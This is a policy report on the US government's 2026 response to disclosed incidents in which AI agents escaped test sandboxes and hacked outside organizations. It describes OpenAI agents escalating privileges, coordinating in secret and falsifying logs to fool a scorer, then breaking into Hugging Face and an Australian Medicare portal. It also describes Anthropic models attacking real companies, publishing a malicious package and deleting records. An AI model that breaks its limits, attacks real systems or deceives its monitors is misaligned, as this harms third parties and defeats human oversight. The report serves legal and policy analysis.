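# The US government's response to the AI agent incidents disclosed by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

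## AI agents and US rules for them before July 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other companies' computers and acted on live government websites during tests. Until then, the Trump administration had relied on voluntary commitments. On October 9 it told AI companies that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional". On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, subpoenaed both companies. By early December the White House had turned towards limiting the companies' liability.

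How much legal force these steps had depends on what US law already required when the first agents got loose, which was very little.

### Agents, sandboxes and tests that get out

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as browsing, running code or submitting forms, to complete a task. According to *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a client advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, a conventional program runs its instructions in a predictable order, whereas an agent makes its own plan and may choose a method that nobody who built or ran it foresaw or authorized.

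Developers therefore have to give an agent tools and a task and watch what it does. They do this in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model's actions away from real systems. Some of the tests measure hacking skill. For those, the developer may switch off the safety filters that normally stop a model from attacking computers, because developers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. A capable model then has instructions to attack something and no filters, so only the sandbox keeps it from attacking real systems.

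Sandboxes usually have some connection to the outside. In the test that led to OpenAI's first disclosure, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the sandbox's only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages from public repositories. The models used a previously unknown flaw in that service to gain higher privileges, then moved from computer to computer across OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

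Anthropic's case was more mundane because its models did not have to break out of their test environments. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left some of those environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. The models reached the production systems of three outside organizations, the live systems that customers and staff depend on.

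A test can also affect the real world without anything that looks like hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it.

The incidents had a precedent in April, when, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a closed-off system and report back. Mythos did so, then went beyond the challenge by building a multistep route to the wider internet.

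### Federal policy in June 2026

The United States had no general AI safety statute. Congress had only a bipartisan discussion draft. The law firm Pillsbury wrote in June that the draft would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws. Federal law also did not clearly require developers to report agent incidents, in which an agent takes actions on real systems that its operator did not intend. As late as November 30, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that no such duty existed.

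President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. He had withdrawn an earlier version a few weeks before, when technology executives had already assembled at the White House for the signing ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) attributes the delay and the changes to allies of the industry, who wanted to make sure that government review would not hold up new models.

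The text, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework, under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model it was building met that threshold;
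- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government on choosing the partners who would get the model early.

The order also barred interpreting any of this as a mandatory licensing or clearance requirement for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nonetheless considered the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release.

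Several agencies share the work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency inside what the administration calls the Department of War, decides which models count as covered. The NSA designs the process and the framework with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, has a consulting role. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was already testing models, although the order does not name it. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with major developers, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) trace this process back to the Biden administration. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to such reviews in May, according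 to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

For the events that followed, the order had a problem of timing and a larger one of subject. The 60 days ran to August 1, so the framework was not yet due when OpenAI's models reached the open internet on July 9. But it would probably have made little difference if it had been ready. The order dealt with what a nearly finished model could do once other people had it, and so it put the government's look at the model shortly before release. The agents got loose earlier than that, during the companies' own testing, and one of the OpenAI models involved was an internal research prototype. Nothing in the order required a developer to tell anyone when a test went wrong. (The administration later struck a further, non-public agreement with the companies on testing before release, Johnson reports, and on September 29 the companies signed the nonbinding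 Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House.)

### What the states required

Three states imposed reporting duties, but only California's were in force when the OpenAI models escaped. According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law on July 7, two days before the escape.

| Law | In force | Deadline for a report | Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | Who receives the ordinary report |
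|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 24 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 24 hours | Attorney general and state emergency management agency |

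The table follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the amended New York text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and, for Illinois, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The California and New York laws apply to frontier developers, which they define as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a report would not have made an incident public.

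The deadlines matter less than the event that starts the clock. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", and New York copied California's definition almost word for word. Illinois tracks it closely too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An event qualifies if it is any of these:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
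- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

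Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met this threshold. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, was more definite about the Hugging Face intrusion, telling a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

That looks right for most of the definition. Nobody has reported a death, an injury, or damage near a billion dollars from any of the 2026 incidents. The deception clause is different because it requires no harm. An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents inside OpenAI's systems had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log is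 a clear example of deceiving a monitor.

KQED seems to misread the law when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute excludes evaluations meant to draw out "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so the exclusion does not obviously apply unless the test was also designed to get them to falsify records.

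The remaining requirement is materially increased catastrophic risk, for which the statute sets no measure. Whether the models met it is arguable. The law lists both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control as ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and here the models did both at once. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, which is very different from causing 50 deaths. Snow's verdict doesn't settle the question, because he gave it before METR published its findings in late August. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, but that statement doesn't address the logs. The claim that no breakout *clearly* met the definition therefore holds up, mostly because of the word "clearly". The stronger claim, that none met it, is open to doubt for the OpenAI incident. The case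 of Anthropic's visa forms is much less debatable, because nothing in Hoefer's account involves the model deceiving Anthropic.

The narrow scope of California's SB 53 was a political choice. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI hack.

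SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other risks, a model getting around oversight while the company uses it internally. A developer can face a fine for breaking its framework, so a breakout could reveal a violation even if the breakout itself isn't reportable. California may accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of its own reporting rule if the federal standard is at least as strict, and New York has the same provision. No such federal standard existed in June 2026.

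### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) already makes it a federal crime for people to intentionally access a protected computer without authorization, and it lets victims sue. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought the Act would ordinarily cover what OpenAI described if a human had done it.

The Act fits poorly here because no human meant to break in. Fischer and Presta read it as requiring proof that the attacker intended to gain access, and they see no clear responsible party when an AI system acts by itself. Alston & Bird reaches a similar view. If a person orders an agent to hack, the agent is a tool and the intent is the person's. If a person gives vague instructions to an agent with known hacking skills, a court may have to ask whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to count as knowing. If the agent does something neither its developer nor its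 operator could have anticipated, criminal intent becomes very hard to prove. The firm adds that evidence that the operator had disabled safety controls or ignored earlier warnings could change the analysis. This bears directly on OpenAI, which had switched off the filters and told its models to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face. Its case therefore falls somewhere between the second and third scenarios.

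Cohen and colleagues, at the law firm Ballard Spahr, think the Act can apply to the companies. They point to a provision covering anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a powerful model with its safeguards off and a path to the internet could be reckless. They cite two cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-replicating program spread across university and military computers without further direction. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a car.

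The provision they quote requires intentional access, even though the resulting damage need only be reckless. Morris wrote his program to spread to other people's machines, and Porsche meant to send its update. No one has shown that OpenAI meant for its models to enter Hugging Face. The legal news site Above the Law attributes the intent to the models instead, which were certainly trying to get in. But prosecutors cannot charge a model, and someone would still have to explain why its purpose counts as the company's.

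On August 4, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI shopping agent, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" a website under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the ruling as helping developers whose customers direct the agent. The ruling may protect a developer less in an internal test, where the developer is also the user. It does not establish the missing intent, though, and no court has yet applied the Act to an agent that accessed a system nobody directed it to access.

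Trump's June order told the attorney general to prioritize Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues think this creates new legal exposure for companies. But as Alston & Bird notes, the order did not expand the Act, and it cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

Civil suits for negligence look more promising for victims because they do not depend on intent. A plaintiff would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that foreseeability gets easier to argue as incidents accumulate. Alston & Bird note that under a recent California law, a company that developed or used an AI system generally cannot escape civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously.

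## The incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, July to September 2026

Hugging Face discovered its break-in itself. Most of the other organizations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into learned of it from the developers weeks or months later, and could not have sued before then.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and on the research prototype. Only a few employees used the prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. In early July, OpenAI was testing both models with ExploitGym, which gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to obtain a secret string, the "flag", which proves that the attack worked.

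OpenAI had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible, because the flaw in question could not be used to break in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually stuck on such tasks. OpenAI had meant every agent to work alone, but the agents used the package service to communicate, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13.

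Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have stopped then. But the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to conclude that the automatic scorer would also check *how* an agent had obtained its flag, so they spent the next days trying to fool that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built one. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. The faked logs were part of this effort, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. On July 11 the agents turned to Hugging Face to look for clues to how the scorer worked. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their assignments.

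Most accounts describe the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI's August 26 technical report also leans toward this explanation, citing the agents' inference that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. METR's account seems better supported, because the agents could already generate the answers by then.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the units that process datasets on the company's platform. They took credentials for its internal systems, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached a live product. They stored stolen material in an account at a second company and relayed their traffic through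 a customer's application at a third, Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI explained all this as an unintended byproduct of models trying to pass a test. It pointed out that the safeguards on its commercial products were off and would have flagged the behavior. This accounts for the attack but not for the failure to stop it earlier, and on that point OpenAI's own chronology is damaging:

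- In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package service. By May 26 an internal team had seen both the notes and some forbidden internet access.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 4 the agents' activity knocked the package service out. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, closed the holes they knew of and let testing resume on July 7.
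- On July 8 agents set up a new message board and reached the public internet again. The following night one of them got past the network controls altogether.

OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company had missed several of them and failed to act. The delay may also have affected the model's behavior. OpenAI trained the prototype during the weeks when the first message board and the first route to the internet existed, so the model may have learned to look for both.

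Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, an alarm went off over agents' activity inside OpenAI's network. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 the two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day, and the details came out five weeks later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions at a round table on July 23, while executives at other AI companies were demanding more information.

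METR's investigation confirms much of this, but not the part about the warnings. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to 13. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact nonpublic information, though METR stated that no unexplained redaction mattered to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the events of May or the quality of OpenAI's response, so the public has only the company's account of those.

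### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. On July 23 it halted all its cybersecurity tests and began searching 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. By July 24 it had found three break-ins, which it described on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth case turned up in August while Anthropic was collecting material for METR. Anthropic included that case in the alignment assessment it published on September 9.

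All four happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside contractor. In each test, a single copy of Claude was told to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. Claude was also wrongly told it had no internet access, and the instructions did not list the systems it should leave alone. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

The oldest case dates from January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has released few details, but its preliminary assessment is that the case is no more severe than the others.

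In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and instead attacked a real company with the same name that it found on the internet. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. Anthropic called this the most serious impact of the three cases it disclosed in July. The September assessment says the model also deleted records, which the July post did not mention.

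Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. The model took hundreds of steps to open an account, including attempts to find money for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had installed it by then. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that routinely examine new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database.

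In the last case, an unreleased research model could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped late in the run, after concluding that the system was real.

In July Anthropic blamed the faulty test setup more than the models. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic said they had "arguably reasonably" treated real systems as part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic retracted most of this and also attributed the break-ins to two faults in the models, which had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had pursued the task recklessly. It also admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

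Several experiments prompted the change. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during its run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility more often but attacked about as much as before. It abandoned its original route for uploading the package only when told outright that a host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated route instead. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because it kept attacking in most replays.

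Other AI models graded much of this material, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But the revised explanation reflects worse on Anthropic than the original did, which makes it more credible. The two explanations are also compatible. Anthropic still thinks a properly sealed test would have prevented all four break-ins, and it found no sign that its models had coordinated with one another or hidden what they did, as OpenAI's models had.

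In a separate case outside the four, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their models during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

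### The Australian Medicare portal

The Medicare case began when OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending, rather than during a hacking test. The agent tried to get nonpublic data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, but failed. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and nonpublic data. AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* dates this to June 18, when it was already the morning of June 19 in Canberra.

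Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the incident at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering billions of agent runs. It told nobody in Australia until four weeks later, on September 9, US time, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

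The email presented the matter as a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and it offered the agency a briefing. These details were useful to a technician, but the wording resembled a tip from an outside researcher, and a reader could easily have missed that OpenAI's own agent had already used the flaw.

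The agency's security staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email arrived, so the Australian government was responsible for part of the delay. The story was public by September 24. AFP's *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reported on the use of a public inbox to alert the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

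### US government sites, a pause and a cancelled model

On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on US federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two. Agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for access to government data but gathered only public information. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI did not confirm that report, but it had thought the incidents serious enough to warn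 the agencies.

Hours later the company announced that it was pausing work on its most capable models. The immediate cause was a separate event on September 20, when an agent in training that should have been searching a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. This time the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alarm reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of OpenAI's document. The company stopped that training run and then extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its top models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. It was the company's second pause of the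 summer. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face attack.

During the pause OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ha, 2026, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*).

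### Tens of thousands of potential incidents

The largest incident count reported in this period came from anonymous sources. On September 26, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months, and that the total could grow well beyond that (Mills, 2026).

An incident was defined as any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. This covered escapes from sandboxes, message boards, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitoring, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Some cases came from real use, and others from tests in which the companies deliberately provoked bad behavior. Very few would count as break-ins, and most were not known to have harmed anyone. "Potential incidents" is a better description, since investigators still had to establish what had happened in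 many of the cases and whether it mattered.

Such a total is unsurprising. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not pass any other way. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 attempts. After finding its fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further case as severe as the four. The scan covered only one company and relied on Claude for the review, so it cannot rule out other severe cases. Still, it suggests that serious break-ins were a tiny fraction of the misbehavior the companies were seeing.

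OpenAI had disclosed other, less serious cases that week, such as its agents posting 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Mills found that some people at OpenAI regarded the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, and that some executives and safety researchers elsewhere doubted any developer could prevent all such behavior.

### How long the news took

The table gives US dates. It draws on the companies' accounts, on Information Age and the AI Incident Database for Medicare, on Condon for the federal websites, and on IANS and 北京商报 for the September 20 event.

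| Incident | Event | Detection by the developer | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 19; link to Hugging Face found July 20 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and research model (Anthropic) | April at the earliest | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
| Early Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
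| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | By August 12 | September 9 | By September 24 |
| SEC and Education Department sites (OpenAI) | Summer | Not given | Not given | September 25 |
| Public chatbot service (OpenAI) | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | None reported | September 25 |

Most of the delay in notifying affected organizations came before the developers knew about the incidents. Anthropic sent notices within three days of finding its first three cases, although one of the three organizations was hard to reach. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. In the Medicare case, however, OpenAI knew for at least 28 days without telling the agency. That is almost twice California's limit for reporting critical safety incidents, though the law would probably not have covered this case.

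The delays mattered to governments because an organization cannot repair a flaw it doesn't know about, and other attackers can use the same flaw in the meantime. Services Australia's portal stayed exposed for 83 days before OpenAI sent its email. Victims also could not count on noticing for themselves, as neither of the first two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything. By the end of September, the US government was in the same position as Australia's. Agents had acted on SEC and Education Department sites and submitted visa forms to the State Department, and the government depended on the companies to tell it what their agents had done on its systems.

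The Trump administration could also complain about late reporting more easily than about the break-ins themselves. The obvious remedy for agents that keep escaping is to slow AI development, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were by then publicly requesting, but Trump had ruled that out. He told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Demanding prompt reports and repairs did not require slowing development. Trump had also just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, which would be hard to do if the government learned of them months late.

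OpenAI could probably have sent its email to Services Australia in August, because a victim can fix a flaw without knowing why a model exploited it. The email described only the flaw and what the agent had read, and didn't try to explain the agent's behavior. The companies did have a reasonable argument for taking their time. Anthropic blamed its hurry to publish in July for an explanation that it had to correct in September, and investigators needed weeks to work out what 1,200 agents had been doing.

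Anthropic didn't know about the January break-in until August, so a reporting deadline would not have helped. A person or program would have had to watch the test as it ran to catch the break-in.

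## The White House accord with AI companies and the Super Intelligence Force

After the summer's break-ins, Trump defended his existing policy. In a Truth Social post on September 21, he dismissed the worry that "AI is going to kill us" and compared it to environmentalists' warnings about climate change, which he also considers false. His main argument was that the United States was ahead of China and that whoever won in AI would win altogether. He also refused to "stifle" the growth of a technology he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet.

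He added that the Justice Department would "rein things in" if companies went too far but, as Johnson points out, did not explain what would count as too far or which law prosecutors would use. The obvious choice, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires an intent to break in, which is very hard to prove when nobody told the agent to do so.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pointed Congress to private lawsuits as another safeguard. He argued that companies would build safer systems if they had to pay for the harm, and that the government should not grant the liability exemption they wanted. Former president Barack Obama objected that the country does not leave the safety of airlines, drugs or food to lawsuits. Lawsuits also have a practical weakness in these incidents, because most victims learned of the break-ins only when the developers told them.

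David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Politico in May that other countries also have advanced AI labs, which American restrictions would not bind. This argument about competition with China is strongest against a pause in AI development and much weaker against audits or incident reports, which take little time. Trump also weakened it on September 29 by insisting that the country was "leading by a lot", since a country with a long lead can accept a short delay. But when asked about the channel for AI incidents that he and President Xi had agreed on the week before, he replied that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China because the United States was leading.

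### What the companies signed

That same day, Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies for lunch at the White House and signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with them. The other signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at the company's developer conference that day. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign.

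The name comes from Trump's preferred term for AI. He signed an order on September 29 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the accord is about the frontier models that companies already train and sell.

It consists of one page of text and one of signatures. The text bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI. It opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and in a way that earns public trust. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have robust processes for resolving problems promptly,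 and four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
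3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The company brings in an independent organization to assess whether the same controls work.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. The signers wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that their companies were committed to them either way.

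The design resembles the way banks and other large companies manage financial risk, with one group running the controls, others checking them and the board overseeing both. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the clause on hacking to the incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. The accord also applies at an earlier stage of development than Trump's June order, because it covers models still in training.

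None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government or a victim about an incident, and the reports go to the company's own board. Under these terms, OpenAI could have fixed whatever let its agent into the Medicare portal, told its directors, and still waited four weeks to email Services Australia. As quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the layers also set no deadlines and let each company decide who counts as an independent auditor.

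### If a company breaks its word

The accord includes no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. ANI reports that the companies are "required" to set up the four layers, but Mascellino writes that they "should", which fits a voluntary document better.

A broken promise could still have legal consequences. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long used it against companies that break public promises to their customers. The signers wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, so they would struggle to argue that the promise was meant only for the president. The FTC would have trouble proving that a company's controls were not "robust", but it could much more easily prove that the company had never hired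 an outside auditor or formed a board committee. The FTC has not brought such a case over the accord, although an agency investigation came to light the day after the signing.

### How much of it was new

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously promised to. For OpenAI and Anthropic, "most" would be more accurate than "some".

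Both companies monitored their models before the accord. California's SB 53 also requires a developer's safety framework to explain how the developer makes sure its staff carry out the safety measures and how it uses outside parties to assess them. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024.

The outside audit was the accord's largest addition. METR had examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, and Anthropic had gathered material for METR. But METR's investigation at OpenAI was brief and did not assess how the company had handled the earlier warnings. An auditor under the accord would have to judge whether the controls work in general, including whether anyone acts on an alarm.

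The accord adds layers of oversight but does not give the internal team, the auditor or the board committee the power to stop a test. Extra layers don't help much if the people in charge of them can overrule or ignore a warning. OpenAI's controls had partly worked, since its monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but staff decided that the test could go on. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI already had a board committee at the time.

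The accord may require more of the other signers. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes and can replace directors who object, so a truly independent committee would be a considerable change. The accord does not explain how Meta should create one.

### The case for self-policing

In support of the accord, Zuckerberg argued that several layers of auditing would build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang argued that companies earn trust through safety, and that trust and innovation do not conflict. Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes Trump calling the document "almost like a constitution". He also praised the companies'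 "tremendous self-policing".

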